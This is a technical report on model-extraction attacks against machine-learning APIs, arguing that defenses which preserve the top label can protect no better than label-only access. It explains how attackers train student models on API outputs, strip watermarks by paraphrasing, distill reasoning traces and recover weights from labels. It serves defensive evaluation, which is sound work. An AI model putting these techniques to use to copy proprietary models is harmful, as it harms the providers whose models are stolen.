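# Why API defenses that preserve the top answer cannot protect a model better than label-only access does

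## What a model API reveals and how output defenses change it

Model extraction is the copying of a machine-learning model by someone who can use it but cannot look inside it. The model is usually behind an API (application programming interface), a service that takes customers' inputs over the internet and returns the model's outputs. The provider keeps the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, on its own servers, but it must release the outputs because they are the product. Someone who collects enough outputs can train a second model to imitate the first. The model behind the API is called the target model, and the copy is called the student. Papers on distillation, in which developers use the same technique to compress their own models, call the target model the teacher.

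A little work on the problem dates from 2005, but most of the literature appeared from 2016 on, according to a survey by Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023), *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*. An attacker might want a copy of a model to avoid paying per query, to learn something about private training data, or to practise getting past a spam or fraud filter. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) found that the cloud services of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML all returned precise confidence values along with each predicted class. With these values, an attacker could copy the simplest models without training anything. A logistic regression with *d* input features has *d* + 1 unknown numbers, and every returned probability supplies one equation, so *d* + 1 well-chosen queries are enough to solve for the whole model. For large neural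 networks, attackers mostly train a student model instead.

### How a student learns from API responses

The attack is ordinary supervised training with the API's outputs in place of human-made labels. The attacker sends unlabeled inputs, such as photographs, to the API and trains the student on those inputs paired with the API's responses. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) simulated this on a large scale in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, sending images from the public ImageNet collection to a classifier trained on 1 billion Instagram pictures.

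Training adjusts the student's parameters so as to reduce a loss, usually the cross-entropy

$$H(p,q) = -\sum_k p_k \log q_k ,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that the API returned for class *k* and $q_k$ is the student's own probability for that class. If the API returns only a label, the attacker sets $p_k$ to 1 for the named class and to 0 for every other.

A query reveals more about a model when it returns full probabilities than when it returns only a label. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gives the standard explanation. A good classifier has only a small chance of mistaking a BMW for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still many times more probable than mistaking the BMW for a carrot. The small probabilities show which classes resemble each other, and a label omits this information.

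Suppose the target model gives a picture of a car the probabilities 0.90 for car, 0.09 for garbage truck and 0.01 for carrot. A half-trained student also gives car 0.90 but splits the rest evenly, with 0.05 for each of the other two classes. For each class, the gradient of the loss with respect to the student's logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) is the student's probability minus the target's, $q_k - p_k$, and training moves the logit in the opposite direction.

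| | Car | Garbage truck | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model's probabilities | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Student's probabilities | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Gradient from full probabilities | 0.00 | −0.04 | +0.04 |
| Gradient from the label "car" | −0.10 | +0.05 | +0.05 |

With the full probabilities, the student leaves the car score unchanged, raises the truck score and lowers the carrot score, which is the correction required to match the target model. With only the label, it raises the car score, which was already right, and lowers the truck and carrot scores by equal amounts. Lowering the truck score moves it further from the target model's.

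The attacker can also make small probabilities count for more in training. When a target model is nearly certain, most of the information is in the ratios of tiny probabilities. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 2 with a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7. Numbers that small hardly affect the cross-entropy, so the attacker raises every probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is called the "temperature", and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. At *T* = 2 the car example becomes roughly 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07, and the difference between truck and carrot weighs more in training. The attacker needs only the target model's probabilities to do this, not access to its internals.

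The points above concern how much an attacker learns from one query. An attacker who sees only labels can send more pictures, including boxy cars that the target model mislabels as trucks, and can recover some of the same structure from where the labels change. *Distilling Double Descent* (2021) offers a theoretical reason why a teacher that gives only hard labels can be as effective as one that gives probabilities, when it labels a large sample of inputs. There is a separate literature on how well an attacker can copy a model using labels alone.

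### What an API can return

The table lists the main kinds of API output, from most to least revealing, for a classifier given the car picture and a language model given the question "What is 17 × 24?" A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token.

| Output | Example of what the attacker receives |
|---|---|
| **Classifier** | |
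| Full probability vector | car 0.90, garbage truck 0.09, carrot 0.01 |
| Rounded probabilities | car 0.9, garbage truck 0.1, carrot 0.0 |
| Top-*k* probabilities (here *k* = 1) | car 0.90 |
| Top label | car |
| **Language model** | |
| Token log-probabilities | the text, and for each token a number such as −0.105 (a probability of 0.90) |
| Reasoning trace | "17 × 20 is 340. 17 × 4 is 68. Together 408. Check: 24 × 17, yes." |
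| Summary of the trace | "Split the product into two easier ones." |
| Generated text | "17 × 24 = 408, since 340 + 68 = 408." |
| Final answer | 408 |

Jagielski and colleagues use nearly the same ranking for classifiers and put raw logits above the probabilities. Whether rounded or top-*k* probabilities rank higher depends on how coarse the rounding is and how large *k* is. The language-model rows are even harder to rank. An API may give log-probabilities for the visible text but no reasoning trace (the intermediate text a model writes before its final answer), or a long trace but no probabilities. A trace can be more useful to an attacker than token probabilities on a one-line reply.

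Providers have moved down this list over the years. *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains* (Zhao and Zhu, 2023) notes that anyone could read every probability from OpenAI's GPT-2, whose weights were public; that an early API for GPT-3 returned the log-likelihood of each generated token; and that the chat API for GPT-4 returned only the text. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have also stopped returning their models' reasoning in plain text. According to *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026), users now see only the final answer or a short summary of the reasoning.

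A classifier's top label is the class with the highest probability, so the same picture normally gets the same label every time. A language model instead usually draws its tokens at random according to their probabilities. If a reply has a 0.09 probability of opening with a certain word, an attacker who sends the same prompt 1,000 times will see that opening about 90 times, and so can estimate a probability that the API never returned. The "hard labels" that Zhao and Zhu analyze are also random draws, so their theorems describe text sampled from a language model better than they describe a classifier's top label.

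When a richer output contains a poorer one, an attacker can get the poorer one by discarding the rest. Anyone can read the top label off a probability vector or extract the final answer from a reply that includes reasoning. Nobody can reliably reconstruct the richer output from a single poorer response.

### How to tell whether a copy is good

Two scores are in common use for classifiers. Extraction accuracy is the student's accuracy on the target model's own test set, measured against the true labels. Agreement is the share of inputs on which student and target model give the same top label, right or wrong. They can come apart quite badly. Take ten test images, of which the target model gets numbers 9 and 10 wrong:

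- Student A gets images 1 and 2 wrong and the other eight right. Its extraction accuracy is 80%, the same as the target model's own accuracy. But the two models differ on images 1, 2, 9 and 10, so agreement is only 60%.
- Student B repeats the target model's mistakes on images 9 and 10 and adds one of its own on image 8. Its extraction accuracy is 70% and its agreement 90%.

A thief who wants a free substitute for the service would choose student A. An attacker who wants a stand-in for testing inputs meant to fool the target model would choose student B. Measuring agreement requires no true labels, so an attacker can do it on any inputs. In practice, agreement has a ceiling below 100%. Jagielski and colleagues trained students on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing pictures, and the students agreed with the target model on only 93.7% of the test set, even when they used the same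 random seeds.

The original papers use several names for what this report calls agreement, which can confuse readers. Tramèr and colleagues call it "extraction accuracy", and Oliynyk and colleagues list "fidelity", "similarity" and "label prediction match" among its other names.

Language model outputs have no single label to compare, so researchers score the student on benchmarks (mathematics problems, programming tasks, open-ended questions) and compare it with a student trained on the undefended model's outputs. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports capability on such tasks separately from similarity to the target model's behavior, which matches the distinction between extraction accuracy and agreement.

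### What the attacker pays, and what the attacker knows

An attack's query budget is the number of queries it uses, which stands in for the attacker's costs. Comparisons between attacks or defenses have to hold it fixed, since a weak attack with 10,000 queries may well beat a strong one with 100. Liu and colleagues run most of their comparisons at 1,000 queries. The cost can be small. In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) describes a few thousand queries costing tens of dollars.

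What the attacker does with the responses matters just as much. In a naive attack, the attacker trains on the defended outputs unchanged. In Jiang's version for language models, the attacker sends each prompt once, stores the reply word for word, and trains without filtering anything. In an adaptive attack, the attacker chooses a method with the defense in mind. The attacker might ask the same question several times and combine the replies, or check the answers and drop the wrong ones. The adaptive attackers in the benchmark by Liu and colleagues paraphrase each reply, or translate it from English into French and back, to remove hidden marks before training on it.

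An attacker who knows a better attack can still use the naive one, so protection measured against the naive attack is the most a defense can offer, and the real protection may be much lower. The simplest adaptive attacks take no extra effort. Suppose a defense changes the probabilities for the car picture from 0.90 for car, 0.09 for garbage truck and 0.01 for carrot to 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35. A naive attacker trains a student model on the altered probabilities, so it learns to give carrot a high probability when shown a car. In a label-only attack, the attacker keeps only the top class of each response, so the training label is "car", just as it would be without the defense. The attacker does not need to know which defense is running, or whether there is one.

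Label-only access has close equivalents for language models. In a text-only attack, the attacker trains on the generated text without token probabilities. In an answer-only attack, the attacker uses only a reasoning model's final answers and discards its written reasoning.

### Sorting defenses by what they leave unchanged

Attackers and honest customers receive the same outputs, so degrading the whole response would hurt both. Defenses therefore usually preserve some part of the response that customers rely on and alter the rest. It is more useful to classify defenses by what they preserve than by the technique they use, because attackers can rely on the preserved part too.

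A label-preserving defense rounds the probabilities that a classifier returns, or distorts them in a more elaborate way, but never changes which class ranks first.

A text-preserving defense hides or changes the token probabilities a language model's API would otherwise return, without changing the distribution of the text the model generates.

Some defenses leave only the model's final answer unchanged and remove, summarize or rewrite its reasoning. Those that rewrite it aim for what *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) calls antidistillation, where the reasoning traces remain useful to readers but are ineffective for training a student model.

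**Selective defenses keep none of the model's true output for some queries.** They give false answers either to queries that look suspicious or to a random share of all prompts. *D-ADD* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) takes the first approach, returning random labels to suspected thieves, and one of the defenses that Jiang tests takes the second.

Returning only labels is a defense, and Tramèr and colleagues discussed it as the obvious countermeasure in 2016. It is the natural baseline for any label-preserving defense because it removes every output that such a defense could distort. Watermarks need a different test because they are meant to help an owner recognize a stolen copy, and they can do this perfectly even when the copy is as good as the original.

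Mei and colleagues remark in passing that an attacker can remove an accuracy-preserving distortion by keeping only the label with the highest probability. If that is right, the strength of the distortion hardly matters, and a defense that looks strong against a naive attack may protect the model no better than returning labels alone. Selective defenses are harder for the attacker to overcome, because a returned label may be false with no sign that it is. What can each type of defense achieve against an attacker who ignores whatever the defense has altered?

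## Why keeping the top answer limits the protection

Lee, Edwards and colleagues (2018) seem to have been the first to state clearly that the label-only attack limits every label-preserving defense. In *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations*, they proposed such a defense, which distorts the probabilities a classifier returns while trying to keep the top class in place. They pointed out that an attacker can still take the top class from each response, so using only labels is "a lower bound of the best attack" against any defense that maintains top-1 accuracy.

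Lee and colleagues did not consider this limit a flaw. They wanted to make every attack fail if it did better than an attack using labels alone, and they described an optimal defense as one that gives the attacker no measurable benefit beyond the final label. By that standard, a perfect label-preserving defense protects a model as well as returning only labels does.

Tramèr and colleagues came close to this argument two years earlier, when they tested rounding as a defense. They compared the attacker's error under rounding with the error at the argument's two extremes, exact probabilities and labels alone. Rounding to four or five decimal places made no difference, and even with two decimal places the attacker did far better than with labels alone. However, the comparison covers only rounding.

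### The argument in steps

Suppose the target model, the number of queries *n* and the way of scoring the student, such as extraction accuracy or agreement, are fixed. Let *O* be the outputs of the undefended API, *O′* the outputs with the defense switched on, and *L* the top labels. Let *A*(*O*), *A*(*O′*) and *A*(*L*) be the best average scores that any attacker could reach with *n* queries to an API that returns *O*, *O′* and *L* respectively. "Any attacker" covers every way of choosing queries and training a student, including methods not yet invented.

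1. An attacker who receives *O′* can work out *L* by picking the largest probability in each response. Anything a label-only attacker can do, this attacker can do too, including choosing each new query in light of earlier labels. So *A*(*O′*) ≥ *A*(*L*).
2. Suppose the provider computes *O′* from *O* alone, perhaps with some random noise. An attacker who received *O* could run the same computation at home and attack the result. So *A*(*O′*) ≤ *A*(*O*).
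3. The protection is the drop in the attacker's best score, *A*(*O*) − *A*(*O′*). Step 1 puts a ceiling on it, and step 2 means that it cannot be negative:

$$0 \;\le\; A(O) - A(O') \;\le\; A(O) - A(L).$$

A defense that preserves the top answer can protect a model by at most the difference between what the best attack achieves with full probabilities and what it achieves with labels alone. Suppose the best attack would produce a student with 90% accuracy from full probabilities and 86% from labels. A provider tests a heavy distortion against a naive attack, sees the student's accuracy fall to 30%, and reports 60 points of protection. An attacker who keeps only the labels still gets 86%, so the real protection is at most 4 points. Making the distortion larger or keeping its formula secret would not raise that limit.

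Step 2 is an instance of a result David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s. Statisticians call *O′* a garbling of *O*, and Blackwell showed that a decision-maker never does worse with the original than with its garbling. This holds whatever the goal, so the argument works for agreement as well as for accuracy.

An attacker who can't tell whether the probabilities are trustworthy can train one student on the full responses and another on the labels, then keep whichever agrees better with the target model's labels on some held-back queries. Tramèr and colleagues used an "extract-and-test" method of this sort when they were unsure how Amazon had set up its models. Every attempt uses the same responses, so trying both attacks takes more computing time but no further queries.

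### Where the premises can fail

The ceiling depends on the defense returning the same label the undefended model would have given, which the defense of Lee and colleagues does not always do. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, their protected model gave the same top label as the original on only 85% of inputs, though its accuracy fell only from 75% to 73%. The distortion tends to preserve the label when one class dominates, so the changed labels are presumably on ambiguous pictures, many of which the original model already got wrong. For a defense like this, the proof still holds for the labels it returns, but a student trained on those labels may do worse than one trained on the original model's labels.

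This limit applies only if the defense keeps the top answer on the attacker's queries, which may be nothing like the customers'. Unchanged accuracy for customers is therefore weaker evidence that the limit applies than it seems. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, use this difference. Their defense sends false predictions for inputs unlike the training data, so the limit does not cover it, and customers lose less than half a percentage point of accuracy. If the attacker's inputs resemble the customers', though, false labels hurt both. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) reports tests of two defenses with about 1% of the labels changed, and concludes that no current proactive defense (one that acts on the model or its responses in advance, without trying to detect the theft) stops label-only attacks on image classifiers.

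Ties are a smaller gap in this argument. Lee and colleagues require the true top class to score at least as high as every other class, which allows ties. Rounding can also create them. If a picture scores 0.504 for car and 0.496 for truck, both scores round to 0.50, and the attacker has to guess. An honest customer has to guess too, unless the API also states the label, which the attacker can then read as well.

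Step 1 also holds for random noise that never changes the top class. If the API draws the label at random, step 1 holds only if the defense leaves the probability of each label unchanged. In either case, an attacker can try to average out noise that the provider draws afresh for each query. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) describes adaptive attacks that try to recover the clean outputs, including one that averages the predictions for several slightly altered copies of an input. Where such an attack works, *A*(*O′*) rises above *A*(*L*) and the real protection falls short of the maximum.

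Some defenses compute the response from more than *O*. The noise might depend on the activity of a hidden layer, or the answer might come from a second private model, as it does for suspicious queries in the system of Kariyappa and Qureshi. Step 2 then fails, because an attacker holding *O* could not reproduce *O′*. The ceiling on protection still holds, since it depends only on step 1, but the defense is no longer guaranteed to do no harm, because the altered output may leak something about the model that the plain probabilities did not.

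An attacker may need a student whose confidence values can be trusted as well as its labels, for example to pass doubtful cases to a human reviewer. The inequality still holds when the score measures how closely the student's probabilities match the target's, but labels are much less useful for matching probabilities. If the target model labels every picture of a certain kind a car, the labels do not show whether it gave that answer a probability of 55% or 99%, and the student that fits them best always gives its top answer 100%. Lee and colleagues found that their label-only student quickly learned the target model's top choices but still reproduced its probabilities poorly after 19,200 queries. The maximum protection on the same API can therefore be small for accuracy and large for confidence values.

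The argument holds the number of queries, *n*, fixed, so it doesn't cover query limits or detection, which can matter a good deal. With labels alone, Tramèr and colleagues matched multiclass logistic regression models on over 99.9% of inputs, but needed 26,000 queries on average, about 100 times as many as with exact probabilities. A cap of 2,000 queries per customer would block that attack but not the one using probabilities. Distorting the probabilities and capping the queries could therefore protect a model much more than either measure alone. However, returning only labels under the same cap would protect it at least as well, and an attacker with several accounts could get around the cap in both cases. Kariyappa and Qureshi similarly object that colluding users can evade defenses that look for suspicious patterns in each user's query history.

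### What measured scores can establish

Nobody can measure *A*(*O*) or *A*(*L*) directly, because both refer to the best possible attack and an experiment tests only one particular attack. If a label-only attack produces a student with 86% accuracy, then *A*(*L*) is at least 86%, give or take sampling error, and so is *A*(*O′*) for every label-preserving defense of that model at that query budget. Better attacks can only raise this lower bound.

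The maximum protection is harder to measure because it is the difference between two such quantities. Subtracting one measured score from the other gives only an estimate. A weak label-only attack makes that estimate too high, and a weak attack on the full probabilities makes it too low.

In *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022) studied attackers who have no images from the target model's training data and generate their own queries. Against CIFAR-10 classifiers with about 94% accuracy, an earlier label-only attack had produced a student with 50% accuracy using 4 billion queries. Their attack, which also used only labels, reached 86% with about 8 million. An estimate of the maximum protection based on the older attack would therefore have been at least 36 percentage points too high.

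The error can even make probabilities appear to hurt the attacker. Against a slightly stronger target model, Sanyal and colleagues list an older attack called MAZE, which uses full probabilities and 20 million queries, at 46% accuracy. Their own label-only attack reached 85% on synthetic pictures with fewer queries. Taken literally, the 39-point difference would mean that probabilities reduce what an attacker can learn, which is impossible because the attacker could always ignore them. When Sanyal and colleagues ran both versions of their own attack with the help of some unrelated photographs, the student reached 94.0% with probabilities and 92.1% with labels. That comparison is a much better guide, though the version with probabilities also had a larger query budget, which may explain part of the 1.9-point gap.

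A careful evaluation would therefore compare the strongest known attack on each side at the same number of queries and call the difference an estimate.

### Text that changes slightly

The same proof applies to a language model with a text-preserving defense, with generated text in place of labels. Many defenses change the text a little, and a slightly weaker version of the argument covers them only for small attacks. The derivation below uses elementary probability and is not a finding from the extraction literature.

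The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Suppose the defense changes the distribution of the response by a total variation distance of at most *ε* for every prompt, whatever came before it.

1. For any one prompt, it is possible to draw an original response and a defended response together, each with its correct distribution, so that the two differ with probability at most *ε*. (Probabilists call this a coupling.)
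2. Over *n* prompts, the chance that at least one pair differs is at most the sum of the separate chances, *nε*.
3. If no pair differs, the attacker holds the same training data in both cases and ends up with the same student.

Call an attack successful if the student passes some fixed test, such as solving 80% of a set of mathematics problems. Then

$$\left|P_{\text{defended}}(\text{success}) - P_{\text{original}}(\text{success})\right| \le n\varepsilon .$$

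With *ε* = 0.001 and *n* = 100, the success probability changes by at most 0.1, so a text-only attack that works 90% of the time on the original text still works at least 80% of the time. At *n* = 5,000, the limit is 5, which is no constraint because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. The limit already reaches 1 at 1,000 queries, the budget Liu and colleagues use for most of their comparisons. To keep it at 0.1 for 5,000 queries, the provider's changes would have to be fifty times smaller, with *ε* = 0.00002.

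Long answers make this harder still, because the changes also add up across the tokens in a response. A defense that moves each token's distribution by only 0.00001 can move the distribution of a 300-token response by as much as 0.003.

An empty bound is not evidence that a defense works. With *ε* = 0.001 and 5,000 queries, the coupling changes at most about five responses on average. Five ordinary-looking changes would be unlikely to ruin a student model, but this argument doesn't exclude the possibility, especially if the provider designs the changes to do damage. Defenses that make small changes to the text therefore have to be tested by experiment.

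### Labels alone as the competing product

An API that returns only labels limits the attacker to *A*(*L*), and step 1 shows that no label-preserving defense can lower that limit. Adding distorted probabilities to a label can therefore make the API more useful to customers but cannot make the model more secure. Kariyappa and Qureshi put label-only access and distorted probabilities in the same category, largely because both withhold the true probabilities and leave the attacker with the top prediction.

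Lee and colleagues started from the objection that leaving out the probabilities makes the service much less valuable. *How to Steer Your Adversary*, a 2022 paper on a later defense, argues more precisely that customers benefit from a guarantee that the returned probabilities stay close to the true ones, and it measures closeness by adding up the absolute changes across all classes. The probabilities for the car picture in the previous section went from 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 to 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35, a total change of 1.00 on a scale that runs to 2. A customer who sends every picture whose top probability is below 0.80 to a human reviewer would now send that one, and pay for a review that the true probabilities make unnecessary.

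A distortion strong enough to defeat attackers may leave customers with little useful information. Lee and colleagues' formula deliberately maps two different true probabilities to the same returned value so that an attacker cannot simply reverse it, but this also prevents customers from reversing it. If the distortion is weak, the returned probabilities stay close to the true ones and may well teach the student nearly as much.

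A provider could also return the label marked "sure" or "unsure". This gives the attacker one extra bit per query and truthfully tells the customer whether the model is sure, which is what most confidence values are used to find out. A label-preserving defense should be more useful than simple alternatives like this one at the same level of protection, and comparing it with an undefended API doesn't test that.

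### The same mistake in membership inference

The same argument has already come up in research on a related problem, membership inference, where an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. This alone can be harmful. If a model was trained only on cancer patients, for example, membership reveals the diagnosis. The usual attack relies on models being more confident about examples they were trained on, so several defenses disguise the confidence values. One of them, MemGuard, changes the probabilities as much as necessary but never changes the top label.

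Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, call this approach "confidence masking" and observe that, by construction, it cannot prevent any attack that uses only labels. Apart from checking whether the model classifies a record correctly, the simplest attack they built adds random noise to the record many times and counts how often the label stays the same. A label that rarely changes suggests that the record is far from the boundary between classes, as training examples tend to be. In logistic regression, the model's confidence always increases with this distance. An attacker can therefore use labels to recover roughly the confidence information that the defense hides.

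The table shows the share of correct guesses on four data sets. Half of the tested records were in the training data, so random guessing scores 50%. The "gap attack" is a crude baseline that guesses a record was in the training data whenever the model classifies it correctly.

| Data set | Confidence attack, no defense | Confidence attack, MemGuard | Gap attack, with or without MemGuard | Noise attack on labels, with or without MemGuard |
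|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 84.0 | 50.0 | 73.9 | 80.3 |
| Purchase | 86.1 | 50.0 | 67.1 | 87.4 |
| Location | 92.6 | 50.0 | 72.1 | 89.2 |
| Adult | 59.9 | 50.0 | 58.7 | 58.7 |

MemGuard protects much less than its results against the confidence attack suggest. On the Location data, it cuts that attack's accuracy from 92.6% to 50%, an apparent protection of 42.6 points. The noise attack scores 89.2% with or without the defense, so the estimated maximum protection is 3.4 points. On Texas, the apparent protection is 34.0 points and the estimated maximum is 3.7. On Purchase, the estimate is slightly negative, which again reflects unequal query budgets. The noise attack used 10,000 queries, while the confidence attack can work from the response to the record itself.

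Choquette-Choo and colleagues trace the original overestimate to attacks that were tuned on undefended models and then run unchanged against MemGuard. These are naive attacks in the sense used here. As a check, they recommend the gap attack, which only tests whether the model's label is right. If an attack that sees confidence values does much worse than the gap attack, the defense is probably masking information that remains available elsewhere. The equivalent check for model extraction compares a student trained on defended probabilities with a student trained on labels from the same responses. If the first is much worse, the evaluators have used a poor attack.

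In their tests, only strong regularization and differentially private training consistently reduced membership inference. Differentially private training limits how much a model can depend on any single training record. Both defenses change the model, and therefore its labels, and reduce accuracy substantially.

Using only labels again required more queries. On CIFAR-10, the label-only attack that searches for the class boundary needed about 2,500 queries per record, costing roughly $0.25, to match the best confidence attack. Choquette-Choo and colleagues doubt that query limits would help much, because an attacker can open more accounts, and even with fewer than 100 queries their attacks beat the gap attack by 4 points. However, their scores are averages over many records. *OSLO* (2024) notes that existing label-only attacks struggle to identify many members while keeping false positives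 rare, so confidence masking may offer more protection against an attacker who needs to be nearly certain about each person.

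## How much labels alone give away: theoretical results

For a few kinds of model, we can use theory to quantify *A*(*O*) − *A*(*L*), the most that a label-preserving defense can protect. Logistic regression is the easiest case, because an attacker can solve for the whole model and we can count the queries needed.

### Logistic regression with and without confidences

A two-class logistic regression multiplies each of *d* input features by a weight, adds a constant *β*, and turns the total into a probability *p*. With *w* for the list of weights and *x* for the input,

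$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+\beta)}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \log\frac{p}{1-p} = w\cdot x+\beta .$$

The second form is linear in the weights and *β*, so *d* + 1 well-chosen queries are enough to recover them when the API returns exact confidences. With *d* = 20, that means 21 queries. Tramèr and colleagues used this method to extract every two-class logistic regression they tried, using an average of 41 queries. The copies' probabilities matched the originals' to within a billionth.

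Now suppose the API returns only a label, which is 1 when *w*·*x* + *β* is above zero and 0 otherwise. The inputs where the total is exactly zero form the boundary between the classes. With two features the boundary is a straight line, and two points on it are enough to draw it. With *d* features it is a flat surface that *d* points determine, unless they happen to line up badly. The attacker can find each point by bisection:

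1. Find one input with label 0 and another with label 1.
2. Query the point halfway between them.
3. Keep the half whose two ends have different labels, and repeat.

After 20 halvings, the remaining segment is about a millionth of its original length. For *d* = 20, this takes 20 × 20 = 400 queries, plus a few to find the starting inputs. The attacker needs about 19 times as many queries as with confidences and recovers the same boundary to within a tiny error.

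A cleverer attacker could not do much better. One label from a two-class model carries at most one bit of information, and fixing 20 numbers to 20 binary digits each takes 400 bits. Without the confidences, an attacker therefore needs roughly one query per parameter for each binary digit of precision. In tests by Tramèr and colleagues, an older attack of this kind took about 50 queries per parameter. Ten more halvings per point, or only 200 more queries in total, locate the boundary about a thousand times more precisely.

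However, labels never reveal how steeply the confidence rises on either side of the boundary. If the provider multiplied all the weights and *β* by the same positive number *c*, every total would keep its sign and every input would keep its label, so no number of label queries could detect the change. For example, the model gives an input whose total is 1 a probability of 73%. With *c* = 5 the probability would be 99.3%, and with *c* = 0.1 it would be 52.5%, but the label is 1 in all three cases.

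Labels therefore leave one of the 21 numbers undetermined. A single exact confidence value, for any input off the boundary, would determine it, so a defense that distorts confidences must never return one that the attacker can recognize as exact. An attacker with some correctly labeled examples could also choose *c* so that the copy's confidence matches how often it is right. That would give a usable model, though its confidences might not match the target's.

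With more than two classes, labels also hide how the model turns its scores into probabilities. Tramèr and colleagues note that two common designs, softmax and one-vs-rest, behave identically when the API returns only the class with the highest score.

For the 20-feature model, the maximum protection may therefore be large at 21 queries. At a little over 400 queries, it is close to zero if the attacker wants a copy that agrees with the model's labels, but no number of label-only queries will reveal the model's exact probabilities.

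### What random labels cost the attacker

A provider might try to make the labels themselves less useful by flipping some of them at random. This is no longer a label-preserving defense, so the ceiling does not apply. Simple bisection breaks down, because one false label sends the search into the wrong half. Other algorithms tolerate the noise. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) cites two that learn a linear boundary in *d* dimensions from roughly

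$$\frac{d}{(1-2r)^2}\,\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

labels, where *r* is the largest probability that a label is flipped (below one half), *ε* is the error the attacker will accept, and the formula leaves out constants and smaller logarithmic factors.

The factor (1 − 2*r*)² comes from averaging. If labels are counted as +1 or −1 and each is flipped with probability *r*, the expected average for a true label of +1 falls from 1 to 1 − 2*r*. The random error in an average of *m* labels shrinks like 1/√*m*, so the true label can be distinguished from the noise once *m* is around 1/(1 − 2*r*)².

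| Labels flipped | Queries, relative to no flipping |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 40% | 25 times |
| 45% | 100 times |

Making one answer in ten wrong would ruin many services but raise the attacker's bill by only a little more than half. To raise the bill a hundredfold, the provider would have to sell labels barely more accurate than coin tosses.

### Learning a whole distribution from samples

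Logistic regression has few parameters. Zhao and Zhu study the opposite extreme, where the target model is a table with a separate row for every possible input, and knowing one row doesn't help the student guess another. Let *S* be the number of possible inputs, *K* the number of labels and *n* the number of samples. Each sample consists of an input chosen at random and a label drawn from the target model's probabilities for that input.

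Zhao and Zhu measure the student's error by the total variation distance between its probabilities and the target's, averaged over inputs according to how often each occurs. An error of 0.1 means the student's probabilities are off by up to about 10 percentage points on a typical input. They ask how fast the best student's error shrinks when the target model and the mix of inputs are as unfavorable as possible. The table gives their rates, with sample counts for *S* = 100 and *K* = 25, the sizes in one of their simulations. The counts leave out constant and logarithmic factors, so only the ratios between them mean much.

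| What the student receives for each input | Error shrinks like | Samples for error 0.1 | Samples for error 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sampled label | √(*SK*/*n*) | 250,000 | 25,000,000 |
| The sampled label and its probability | *SK*/*n* | 25,000 | 250,000 |
| The sampled label and the full distribution | *S*/*n* | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The rates depend on what the student still has to estimate. With labels alone, it estimates each probability by counting how often the label appears, so cutting the error by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many samples. If the API also returns the probability of the sampled label, the student learns that probability exactly the first time the label appears for a given input, and the only remaining error comes from labels it has not yet seen. With the full distribution, one sample gives the student the probabilities of every label for that input.

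An attacker can still waste the extra information. Zhao and Zhu prove that the obvious approach, weighting each sample's cross-entropy loss by the probability of its sampled label, fails however much data the student has. Likely labels already appear more often, so the weighting counts their probability twice, and the student learns probabilities proportional to the squares of the true ones. If the target gives 0.90 to car, 0.09 to garbage truck and 0.01 to carrot, the student gives them about 0.990, 0.010 and 0.0001, which is worse than if it had ignored the probabilities and counted labels. Matching the logarithms of the probabilities by squared error avoids the problem and reaches the rate in the table.

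These are large gaps. At an error of 0.01, withholding the distribution multiplies the attacker's bill by 2,500. But they measure how well the student reproduces probabilities, and they assume the hardest possible target. Zhao and Zhu also give a bound for students that see only labels when the target is nearly certain of its answers:

$$\text{error} \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{\xi\,SK}{n}} + \frac{S}{n},$$

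where the symbol ≲ means "at most, up to a constant" and *ξ* is twice the probability that the target gives to everything except its top label, on the input where it is least certain. If the target is at least 99.9% certain on every input, *ξ* is at most 0.002. With 250,000 samples the bound falls from about 0.1 to about 0.005. A confident model has less to hide.

A classifier that always returns its top label fits the same table differently. Repeating a query never reveals that the car had a probability of 0.90, so the error in the probabilities need not shrink to zero at all. For agreement, however, the gap disappears. A student that has seen an input once knows its top label, whether the API returned the label or the whole distribution, and on an unseen input both students can only guess. (This is a simple consequence of the setup and not one of Zhao and Zhu's theorems.)

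### Recovering a neural network's weights from labels

Most classifiers worth stealing are neural networks, which have far more parameters than a logistic regression and a curved or jagged boundary. Cryptographers have studied whether an attacker can recover a network's weights. The networks they study are made of layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then applies an operation called ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Block ciphers have a similar structure, in which secret linear steps alternate with public nonlinear ones, so the cryptographers adapted their methods for finding cipher keys.

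Earlier attacks read the network's raw numerical outputs at high precision. In *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) note that four earlier papers had described label-only access as a defense against exact extraction, then break that defense for very small networks.

Their attack builds on the logistic-regression case. As long as no neuron switches on or off, a ReLU network is a linear function of its input. The attacker finds a point on the class boundary by bisection, then takes small steps from it in each direction to work out the tilt of the boundary there. If only one neuron in a layer is on at that point, and every neuron in the previous layer is on, an attacker who already knows the earlier layers can compute that neuron's weights from the tilt. With one such point for each neuron, the attacker can recover the network layer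 by layer.

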